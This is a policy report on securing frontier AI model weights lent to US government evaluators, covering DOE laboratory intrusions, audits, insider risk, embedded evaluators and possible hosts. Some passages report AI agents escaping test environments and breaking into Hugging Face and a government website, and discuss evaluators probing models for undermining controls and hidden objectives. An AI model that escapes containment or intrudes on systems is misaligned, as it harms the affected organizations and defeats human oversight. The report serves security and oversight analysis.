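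The findings matter much more if the weights are on a laboratory's unclassified side. Many foreign scientists work there, and the Select Committee found that researchers tied to China's defense sector had gained access, directly or indirectly, to DOE's advanced computing. A developer that agreed to put its model on a shared, unclassified machine would be relying on the oversight the committee criticized.

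Recruitment remains a risk after the study ends, even for a closed group. A scientist who spends a year learning how a frontier model works inside, and how to get around its safeguards, will have skills that any AI company would pay for. Most of what she knows may be the developer's trade secrets rather than classified information, so federal secrecy law might not cover it. A foreign university could recruit her with an ordinary job offer. The developer can require a confidentiality agreement but would have trouble enforcing it abroad, and a lifetime ban on related work would drive good scientists away from the study. This is another reason to limit what each person learns about the training methods.

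A small group also makes careful vetting practical. Two analysts could not keep up with thousands of papers, but they could study 30 people closely, check their publications in other languages and repeat the exercise every few months. Before it accepts the weights, a laboratory should be able to answer these questions:

- Who can reach the weights or the machine that holds them, counting administrators, repair technicians and security staff?
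- Does any of them have a job, title, grant, award or unpaid position from a foreign institution, or an offer of one?
- Who checks their answers against outside sources, and can the checkers read the relevant languages?
- How soon would the laboratory learn about a new foreign appointment after the first check?
- What should a scientist do when a recruiter makes contact, and can she report it without automatically losing her place in the study?
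- Who decides whether to suspend someone's access, and how quickly can that happen?
- Does the laboratory put the same questions to everyone, whatever their ancestry or country of birth?
- What have the scientists agreed not to share or work on after they leave, and for how long?
- If an outside review finds security failures and DOE classifies the results, who at the developer will be able to read them?

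## Network intrusions and security audits at the laboratories

Hackers have broken into the laboratories' unclassified networks, or outside systems holding laboratory data, several times since 2007. In the cases below, officials and the press reported no known loss from a classified network. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer that would send its weights to a classified network. But in 2023 auditors found that DOE was not monitoring all of its classified networks, so a theft could have gone unnoticed.

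### Intrusions from 2007 to 2025

The April 2011 attack on Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began with an email disguised as a note from human resources, which linked to a malicious web page, according to Popular Science (2011). Softpedia's *IE 0 Day Exploited to Infect Oak Ridge National Laboratory Computers* reports that 57 employees clicked the link but that the page infected only two computers. The page used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

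The malware was inactive for a week and then began sending out data. Silicon UK's *US Nuclear Lab Stops Web Access After Phishing Email* reported that administrators noticed at once and cut off the whole laboratory's internet access on April 15. eWeek reported that the laboratory was still offline ten days later. The attackers seem to have targeted business systems and not reached the supercomputers or more sensitive networks.

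The laboratory's deputy director put the loss at a few megabytes, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* gives about one gigabyte and lists China as the suspected sponsor. Even a gigabyte is a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, so an alarm that detected this transfer should also detect the theft of such a model's weights, unless the thief sent them very slowly or by an unmonitored route.

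Oak Ridge employees had already fallen for phishing emails in 2007, when attackers sent them about 1,100, according to CIO Insight's *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs*. The first possible theft was on October 29. On December 3 the director wrote to staff about the attack, though the laboratory may have noticed it earlier. Management did not believe the attackers had taken classified data.

In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network-management software. Customers installed the updates, so the hackers didn't need anyone to click a link. The tampered updates went out from March, and a security company discovered them in December. DOE then said it had found the malware only on business networks and that NNSA's essential national security work had not been affected. A laboratory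 that installed a supplier's update on the machine holding the weights could give an attacker access in the same way, although an air gap would make it harder to get anything out.

In November 2023, thieves took personnel records from Idaho National Laboratory without entering its network. The laboratory's *Data Breach Information* says they broke into a test environment for its human-resources software, which ran on Oracle's federally approved cloud with a subcontractor's support. The thieves stole names, Social Security numbers, salaries and bank details. The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab* reported that the breach affected 45,047 people, including spouses and dependents. A recruiter for a foreign service could use such records to look for employees who need money.

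The theft affected people employed on June 1, 2023, and nobody who joined later, so the test environment apparently held an old copy of the live data. A spare copy of the weights in a test environment would be exposed in the same way.

*Idaho National Nuclear Lab Targeted in Major Data Breach* (Dark Reading, 2023) dates the breach to November 19. The laboratory learned of it quickly, on November 20, but the thieves posted the data online. A foreign government that had copied a model would keep quiet about it, so the theft could take longer to discover.

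On July 18, 2025, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document-management software against DOE, including NNSA. DOE's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed the attack and said it had affected only a small number of systems, partly because of DOE's wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, Cyber Daily reported. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that NNSA was one of hundreds of victims and that, according to Microsoft, three Chinese groups had been using the SharePoint flaws since as early as July 7.

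The attackers also got into the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* notes that Microsoft released its fixes on July 19, a day too late. The evidence that NNSA's secrets were safe is fairly weak. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) relied on one unnamed person, who said only that no loss of sensitive or classified information was known.

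| Intrusion | Entry point | What the attackers reached | Known loss | Time to detection | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | Phishing email and a browser flaw | Business systems | A few megabytes to one gigabyte | About a week | Apparently untouched |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered software updates | DOE business networks | Unclear | About nine months after the first updates | No effect on essential NNSA work, according to DOE |
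| Idaho, 2023 | Test environment on a vendor's cloud | Personnel data outside the laboratory's network | Records of 45,047 people | About a day | Untouched; the laboratory's own network was not breached |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaw in document-management software | A small number of DOE and NNSA systems | None known | Unclear | No known loss of classified information |

Staff sometimes put classified information on the wrong computer, where an attacker could find it without reaching a classified network. In September 2025 the Department of Energy notified the contractor that runs the Nevada National Security Sites of an investigation into classified work on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) does not establish that the contractor broke the rules. A study of model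 weights would face the same danger whenever a scientist saved a retrained model or a record of its internal activity on an unapproved computer.

### GAO on the insider-threat program

DOE created its Insider Threat Program in 2014 to combine what its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices knew about possible insider threats. In May 2023, GAO found that the program still did not meet seven of the 26 minimum standards for federal agencies. The most serious gap for a custodian of weights was that DOE did not fully monitor user activity on all its classified networks. Officials had not worked out how many stand-alone classified networks the department had.

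A laboratory might well choose a stand-alone network for a borrowed model because it has few users and no outside connections. If DOE had not counted that network, the program would not be monitoring it if an employee copied the files. DOE officials told GAO that they could still respond if someone detected a problem by other means. That would depend on a colleague or the laboratory's own staff noticing something.

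DOE had been slow to act on earlier advice. Since 2015, four independent reviewers had given it about 50 findings and recommendations. NASA, one of the four, ended an assistance agreement worth about $1.7 million early after DOE made too little progress.

GAO added seven recommendations and has since closed five. According to GAO's tracking page, DOE had partly addressed the other two as of spring 2026. In those two, GAO asked DOE to track what it does about reviewers' findings and to assess the staff, money and technology the program needs.

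The closures are real progress, but four of the five are based on an order that DOE revised in December 2024. The order puts the center that analyzes insider threats under the program's senior official and specifies contractors' duties. It sets requirements for the laboratories, but a developer would still need to find out whether they meet them. None of the seven recommendations was specifically to count DOE's classified networks or finish monitoring them, so DOE could satisfy all seven without doing either.

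### The inspector general on unclassified networks

DOE's Office of Inspector General reviews the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year. For fiscal year 2024, it examined 29 locations, including some that are not laboratories, and did not name them in the published results. According to its report, *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), DOE had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. The office issued 79 new ones, and DOE quickly closed three of them, leaving 120 open at the end of the year.

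Many of the weaknesses were basic. At one location, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had unsupported software with serious flaws. At another, 10 of 15 tested servers were missing updates, and a year later 17 of 18 were. Faster updating would force less capable attackers to find new flaws, though it would not have stopped the Oak Ridge or SharePoint attacks, which used flaws that had no fix yet.

The findings on administrators are more relevant to model weights. The accounting firm KPMG scored six of the sites from 1 to 5, with 4 counting as effective. Five of the six scored 4 on secure logins for administrators. No site scored above 3 on limiting and reviewing what administrators could do after logging in, or on preventing data from leaving. The sites were therefore much better at keeping out a stranger with a stolen password than at stopping their own administrators from misusing their access.

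Three locations also had gaps in their logs of user activity or system changes. At one site, the people who controlled access also controlled the logs, so a dishonest administrator could have erased evidence of misconduct. At another, system administrators could read details from employees' personnel security files, which would help a spy decide whom to recruit.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and makes 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations. The office withheld the status of the findings, so the public cannot tell how many DOE has fixed.

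In a broader audit in May 2026, KPMG found that some contract terms on cybersecurity were outdated and that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). The contract terms matter because a new federal rule may not bind a laboratory's operator until DOE writes it into the contract. DOE agreed with all 11 recommendations. In December 2025, the inspector general had also warned that DOE lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported.

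In April 2026 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the department had taken the necessary steps to share information about cyber threats. Such sharing could help a laboratory learn about an attack that another agency or a company had already seen.

Much less is public about classified systems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Management Concerns at the Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence* (2025) made two recommendations to keep secure rooms at DOE's Washington headquarters in line with intelligence community rules. This is some evidence of how DOE looks after classified spaces, but a headquarters office has different staff and equipment from a laboratory's computer room.

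| Review | Subject | Recommendations | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2023 | Insider-threat program | 7 | 2, both partly addressed |
| Inspector general, fiscal 2024 | Unclassified networks | 79 new and 44 older | 120 at the end of the fiscal year |
| Inspector general, fiscal 2025 | Unclassified networks | 73 | Withheld |
| Inspector general, May 2026 | Cybersecurity governance | 11 | Unclear; DOE planned to act on all 11 |
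| Inspector general, January 2025 | Secure rooms at headquarters | 2 | Unclear |

These totals are a poor way to compare years or sites. The number of recommendations in the annual cybersecurity review nearly doubled from fiscal 2023 to 2024, which could mean either that security got worse or that auditors looked harder. Each recommendation also counts equally in the totals, although one open recommendation about the machine that will hold the weights matters more than 20 about payroll software.

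### How AI partnerships could attract attackers

In the CSIS essay *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Washington think tank, argues that bringing AI companies into the laboratories widens the "attack surface," the places where an attacker could try to get in. Wentz accepts that classified weapons systems run on air-gapped networks but does not consider them immune to attack. His main concern is the less restricted systems around them, such as the staging areas where staff prepare data, the clusters that run scientific models, and the cloud tools that partners share.

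As the laboratories' own systems become harder to penetrate, attackers have more reason to go after a partner with weaker security. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen API keys and cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets. He worries most about the proposed American Science Cloud, which would share scientific data among government, industry and universities.

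The Idaho breach supports this part of the argument, since the thieves got what they wanted from a vendor's test system without attacking the laboratory. A partner can also be untrustworthy from the start. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a former Sandia employee who used an official position to influence the award of seven subcontracts to a company the employee owned with a brother. The report does not allege espionage, but a spy could use the same method to get a company into the supply chain.

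Unlike a science cloud, a weight study would need no pool of data open to universities, and the developer and laboratory could keep the model on one machine. They would still need a staging machine to receive the files, check them for malware and prepare them for the classified network. If that machine has an internet connection, the weights could be stolen before they cross the air gap.

Wentz's second argument is that a break-in at a weapons laboratory could lead to escalation. A foreign service might break in only to steal a company's AI model, but American officials could reasonably suspect it was exploring nuclear systems. They might then retaliate much more strongly than they would for the theft of a trade secret. An attack on the company's own data center would be less likely to cause that confusion.

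He also suggests that if attackers know the United States might treat a theft from a nuclear site as a serious provocation, some may decide the model isn't worth stealing. Moving a copy to a laboratory could therefore discourage attempts to steal it, even though it creates another place to attack.

The deterrent is probably weak. It works only on attackers who know whose network they are in and expect the United States to identify them. A group that attacks hundreds of SharePoint servers at once may not have singled out NNSA, and an intelligence service that already spies on the weapons laboratories has accepted much of the risk. Deterrence also does not protect the developer's original copy, which attackers could still steal without provoking a nuclear power over its weapons.

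The danger of a misunderstanding is harder to judge, and Wentz does not cite a case in which one led to retaliation. A laboratory could reduce that danger by keeping the model on a machine with no weapons data and no connection to weapons systems, so that investigators could tell more easily what an intruder was after. OpenAI's model at Los Alamos runs on a machine that weapons scientists also use, which makes an intruder's aim harder to determine.

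### What audits and a clean record can prove

Audits are good at finding missing controls. An auditor can check whether a server has the latest updates, whether an administrator can delete logs, or whether the laboratory removes former employees' accounts. These findings are useful because they don't depend on anyone having detected a theft.

Audits are much worse at finding past thefts. If a site did not record who copied a file, an auditor who arrives a year later usually cannot find out. A site with poor logging may even appear to have a better history than one with good logging, because it detects fewer incidents. DOE reported about 250 insider-threat incidents in 2017, about 100 of them serious, and most were mistakes such as sending classified information over unclassified systems. A spy who took care to avoid detection would be less likely to appear in that count than an employee who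 made a mistake.

The inspector general's staff only checked controls and scanned for known flaws, which is a more limited test than hiring skilled people to break in by any route they can find.

As with the o3 copy at Los Alamos, the lack of any publicly known theft from a classified network is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that spies steal something from a classified network in one year out of five, the laboratory notices 30% of the thefts, and the government makes 20% of those public. The public would then hear of a theft in about 1.2% of years, and there would be an 89% chance of hearing nothing for a decade.

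If spies succeeded in one year out of a hundred, the chance of a decade with no publicly reported success would be about 99%. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should, after ten such years, put the chance of the lower one at about 53%, barely above the 50% they started with.

Secrecy limits outsiders' view of the audits too. The DOE Office of Inspector General withheld all of its February 2025 letter, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), because it contained controlled information. A developer considering one building and one network shouldn't have to rely on department-wide summaries. The laboratory can show the details to a few of the developer's people under a confidentiality agreement, or to the developer's cleared staff if the details are classified.

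### Checking one site

Before anyone sends weights to a site, the laboratory should be able to produce the following:

- A list of open audit findings for the network that will hold the model, with the age of each one. Repeated findings and those that managers rejected deserve the most attention.
- The date and results of the last penetration test by outsiders. The report should show how far the testers got, whether they tried the help desk and administrator accounts, and whether anyone tested the fixes afterward.
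- The time between entry and discovery for each recent intrusion and each test. It matters whether the laboratory's own staff raised the alarm or learned of the problem from someone else.
- A map of every system that would hold the weights, even for an hour, including staging machines, test environments, backups and anything a vendor runs.
- Proof that the site monitors users on that particular classified network, and that the administrators cannot alter or delete the logs.
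- The cybersecurity terms in the operator's contract and in those of the subcontractors who maintain the machine, with the date DOE last updated them.

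## Comparing a laboratory with other places to do the study

A laboratory that passes every security check could still be the wrong place for a study, because another host might do the work with less risk. The government has at least six choices: a weapons laboratory, an open-science laboratory, the developer's own offices with government evaluators on site, a commercial cloud approved for classified work, the NSA, or one of the research centers that work for the Department of Defense. Every choice except the developer's offices would require making a new copy of the weights.

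### How secure the developers are

The developer keeps its own copy of the weights wherever the study takes place, and a study at the developer's site can be only as safe as the site itself.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Google has a strong reputation for security, but one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, took trade secrets from it. By Thiergart's account, he left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Documents are much smaller than a terabyte of weights, so a limit on how fast data can leave a network might stop a theft of weights but miss one like Ding's. The developers' main weakness may be the number of employees who can reach something valuable.

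Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a set of rules the company wrote for itself on developing more dangerous models. Under the 2025 version, the company would add security protections before rolling out a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The company had also said it would search its offices for hidden surveillance devices, and confirmed that it had built an in-house security team. These are sensible precautions against spies, but Anthropic did not promise that its ASL-3 security standard would stop a state that designs a new attack for a specific target, and a weapons laboratory has to plan for such an attacker. Protections that start at rollout may also come late for a model that employees already use internally.

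Developers have had trouble containing their own models too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and that a series of similar admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control."

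None of these incidents is a known theft of weights, but an agent that can leave its test environment might also be able to copy a model out of it. An air-gapped laboratory would contain such an agent better than a company network with an internet connection. But the laboratory would need to keep the agent on a separate machine, because an escaped agent could otherwise reach nuclear weapons data.

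### What the developers promised evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

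Anthropic was the first developer to let an outside team work inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

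Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look at alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding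 good results.

Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

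The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, but thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI tied the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that asks for outside assessment, and left out Altman's stronger pledge. That seems a fair reading, since employees don't usually need permission to talk to a colleague.

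### Whether embedded evaluators may work on the weights

The public terms leave it unclear whether any of these evaluators may read, copy or retrain a model's weights. In an announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said that assessors would get "model checkpoints" where an evaluation needed them. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights from some point in training. Assessors with access to one might be able to open the files, or might only be able to send prompts to the model.

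Goodfire's work probably comes closest to a weight study. It will use its tools for analyzing models' internal activity to monitor training runs at OpenAI and debug unwanted behavior. It will also publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a research supplier to the company it assesses.

Anthropic's terms suggest that METR's team can't freely open the model's weight files. The team isn't allowed to see the model's architecture, or design, because Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak it. The weight files would reveal a good part of that architecture, since they show how many tables the model has and how large each one is. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent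 chez Anthropic*. The team could still use software that runs experiments on the model and returns only the results.

A weight study at the developer's site is possible in principle but unproven. A government team would have to negotiate permission to record internal activity and retrain the model, as it would for a copy in a laboratory. The developer would risk less by agreeing, because the altered weights would never leave its machines.

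### Sending government evaluators to the developer

The best reason to work at the developer's site is to avoid making and delivering another copy. The evaluators still add some insider risk. At the earlier assumption of a 1 in 10,000 chance per person per year, six evaluators would add 0.06% a year, compared with the 3% a year assumed for a laboratory holding a copy. If their presence led the developer to fix a weakness and cut its own risk from 10% to 9%, the study would reduce the overall risk.

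Evaluators inside the company can also see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A laboratory that received only a copy of the weights could not study any of that. The argument is good, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time.

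Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI, a government evaluator, has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies it evaluates. At the developer's site, CAISI's staff could use machines that already run the model.

Even so, a few people inside a large company can examine only a small part of what it does. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." A weight study would also produce a lot of data and would probably take months.

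Evaluators who can reach a developer's training systems could also sabotage its models. Thiergart warns that foreign states may try to sabotage advanced models as well as steal them, perhaps so gradually that the developer doesn't notice, and a spy among the evaluators could help them. Tampering with a separate copy in a laboratory wouldn't affect the original. At the developer's site, evaluators should therefore be able to read the original and retrain a temporary version, but not change anything the company will later use.

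Independence is the harder problem. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who examines them. Funding can also be a problem. METR takes no money from AI companies and depends on individual donors, foundations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

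Government staff would be closer to bank examiners, since taxpayers would pay them and their agency could choose them. But they would have no legal right to enter, and under the present voluntary system a developer could ask them to leave as soon as they found something embarrassing.

The developer's site is weakest for classified work, which the company's ordinary machines can't handle. The developer could build a secure room with an isolated computer, but it would have to copy the model onto that computer, and the government would have to approve the room and everyone who entered it. The site would then lose its main advantage for the studies that most need weapons scientists.

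### What the laboratories offer

The strongest case for the weapons laboratories begins with their experience protecting secrets that powerful states badly want. They have cleared staff, armed guards and air-gapped networks, and Los Alamos has run a closed OpenAI model on one of those networks. They also have the nuclear expertise to judge a model's answers. A laboratory could run and retrain its copy without the developer seeing the questions or choosing which results the laboratory received.

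However, the laboratories have lost secrets to insiders, and DOE has been slow to fix known weaknesses in its monitoring. The comparison with nuclear secrets is also less reassuring than it sounds, because more kinds of thieves would want a model than a bomb design.

The scientists' knowledge is the better argument for choosing a laboratory, but it doesn't settle where the copy should be kept. A scientist at Livermore could use a secure line to question a model on a classified cloud or in an NSA building. The scientists' expertise is a strong reason to include them in a nuclear study, but a weaker reason to make the laboratories custodians. If the scientists need to record the model's activity and try new experiments every day, working on the same site as the machine would help.

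A laboratory would sometimes need help from the people who built the model, which may be difficult to get. Thiergart thought developers' engineers would refuse to move to the desert to work beside a secure data center. A few weeks at Los Alamos is a much smaller request, but many of those engineers could not enter a classified building at all because they aren't US citizens.

An open-science laboratory could host visiting engineers more easily, and several such laboratories have very large supercomputers. But most of those machines are unclassified and serve many outside researchers, including foreign ones. Putting a borrowed frontier model on one would create another copy that could be stolen, with few of the protections that justify using a laboratory. Such a laboratory would be a better place to develop research methods on openly published models, which don't need protection from theft.

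### The NSA, defense research centers and classified clouds

The NSA already has a legal role in judging models' cyber capabilities, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was seeking "access to all the models," according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Such access could mean using a company-hosted service or running a model in an environment the government controls. Only the second might make the NSA a custodian. Kosiba would not confirm whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

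The NSA has the right experts for a study of hacking ability, and it knows better than most organizations how a foreign state would attack a network. It knows much less about nuclear weapon design. Its own secrets have also leaked, as in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified NSA documents he had copied.

The NSA also has uses for these models beyond testing them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, during a supply-chain dispute involving the company. That experience would give the agency a reason to keep any weights it received. A developer might reasonably worry that a copy supplied for a 30-day test would become a tool for intelligence work, much as o3 became a tool for weapons science at Los Alamos.

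The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another objection to relying on the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The proposal, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, would have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, though cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

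Liu suggests four candidates: a security engineering center run by the nonprofit MITRE, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, so Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable.

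This is a good argument for independent assessors, and it would apply to most of the DOE laboratories too, since 16 of the 17 are federally funded research centers of the same legal type. It is less relevant to who should hold the weights, because having no financial stake in a model doesn't make a center better at protecting it. A center could check whether the NSA's tests measure what they should without having a copy of any model. If it did need a copy, it would become a new custodian with the same risks from insiders and suppliers as a laboratory.

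Classified clouds are attractive because the companies that build them already run frontier models for commercial customers. Amazon sells access to Claude and built the cloud that NNSA approved in June for Secret Restricted Data. A developer that trusts Amazon with one copy of a model might accept a second copy in a classified data center more readily than one at a laboratory whose staff it doesn't know. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories could then share that copy instead of requesting separate ones.

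Amazon, the cloud provider, is an investor in Anthropic, as NBC DFW notes, and might have a commercial reason to favor one developer or learn about another. NNSA also plans to connect many sites to its cloud, so a model there would need dedicated machines. Amazon's administrators might also be able to reach the weights.

### The six hosts side by side

The table rates each host for a study that requires full access to the weights. The ratings are judgments, and "unclear" means there is too little public information to choose a rating.

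| Criterion | Weapons laboratory | Open-science laboratory | Developer's site | Classified cloud | NSA | Defense research center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New copies created | Poor: one, plus retrained versions | Poor: one, plus retrained versions | Good: no lasting copy, unless the questions are classified | Poor: one, though several laboratories could share it | Poor: one, plus retrained versions | Poor: one, plus retrained versions |
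| People with access | Fair: few on a dedicated machine, more on a shared one | Poor: most large machines have many users | Good: the study adds only the evaluators | Fair: adds the provider's administrators | Fair: a small team, but others may want to use the model | Fair: a small team and its administrators |
| Cleared staff | Good: many, including weapon designers | Fair: only some laboratories do classified work | Poor: many technical staff are not US citizens | Good: classified work requires them | Good: many, with cyber expertise | Good: they already do classified defense work |
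| Suitable computing | Good: Venado already runs o3 | Good: very large machines, mostly unclassified | Good: the model already runs there | Good: renting out AI chips is the provider's business | Unclear: the agency keeps its capacity secret | Unclear: each center would have to show what it has |
| Independence from the developer | Fair: DOE pays for it, but its scientists use OpenAI's model | Fair: DOE pays for it, but works with AI companies | Poor: the developer controls the machines and much of the access | Poor: the provider may sell the model or own part of the developer | Fair: no commercial stake, but it wants to use the models | Good: its agreement with the government restricts outside work |
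| Exposure to foreign intelligence | Poor: spies already want its weapons secrets | Poor: many foreign visitors and internet connections | Fair: already a target, so the study adds little | Fair: an attractive target, but off the internet | Poor: spies already want its intelligence secrets | Fair: a target because of its defense work |
| Power to detect theft | Fair: an air gap leaves few ways out, but DOE did not monitor every classified network in 2023 | Poor: auditors found weak controls on data leaving DOE's unclassified networks | Unclear: outsiders rarely see the security logs | Unclear: depends on logs that the provider keeps | Fair: skilled staff, but Snowden got documents out | Unclear: little public evidence |

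A single criterion can decide the choice of host, so counting "good" ratings is a poor way to choose. If the study's questions contain Restricted Data, the host must have suitably cleared people and an approved machine, however well it rates on other criteria. Clearances matter much less when none of the questions are secret, and the risk of creating another copy of the weights then matters more.

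A weapons laboratory and a classified cloud are the realistic places to test a model's nuclear knowledge. The cloud is better if scientists at more than one laboratory only need to question the model and grade its answers. If they need to retrain it on classified data, the laboratory is better, because the retrained weights would contain secrets that a commercial provider has no reason to hold.

The NSA should supply the expertise for a study of cyberattacks, but it would rarely need to host the study. Its staff could do most of the work over a connection to the developer or sitting beside the developer's engineers.

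A search for hidden objectives should start at the developer's site, where evaluators can see the training data and earlier versions of the model as well as the finished weights. The choice is harder when the government has reason to distrust the developer. A defense research center would then be the most independent host, but DOE's weapons laboratories have the only publicly known experience of installing a closed model on a classified machine. The Department of Defense would have to find out whether any of Liu's four candidates could do the same before sending one a frontier model.

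Embedded evaluators could help the government recognize when it has reached that point. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work. A government team with the same right could list the analyses it requested, which ones the developer refused and why, and use that record to justify asking for a copy of the weights.

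## What developers would require before handing over weights

Under the present voluntary system, a developer can refuse to share a closed model's weights, so a government team that wants a copy has to offer terms the developer will accept. No developer has published the terms on which it would lend its weights for study, and OpenAI and Los Alamos have not released their agreement on o3. Public documents contain a few of the likely terms, but outsiders have to infer the rest from DOE's standard contracts and developers' past behavior.

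### What is on the record

Section 3(b)(ii) of Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing to an official list of these requirements. It calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure when a developer gives the government early access to a model, but it gives no details beyond these headings. In August, officials finished the framework that should supply the details. A month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

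The government's testing agreements are also mostly unpublished. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without giving their text. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers will accept some government terms for testing, but the announcement doesn't mention any transfer of weights.

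Some developers now support compulsory testing, but a developer can do so and still insist that the model stay on its own machines. OpenAI called for CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing and letting governments block high-risk releases. His proposal goes well beyond the disclosure law he had urged Congress to pass.

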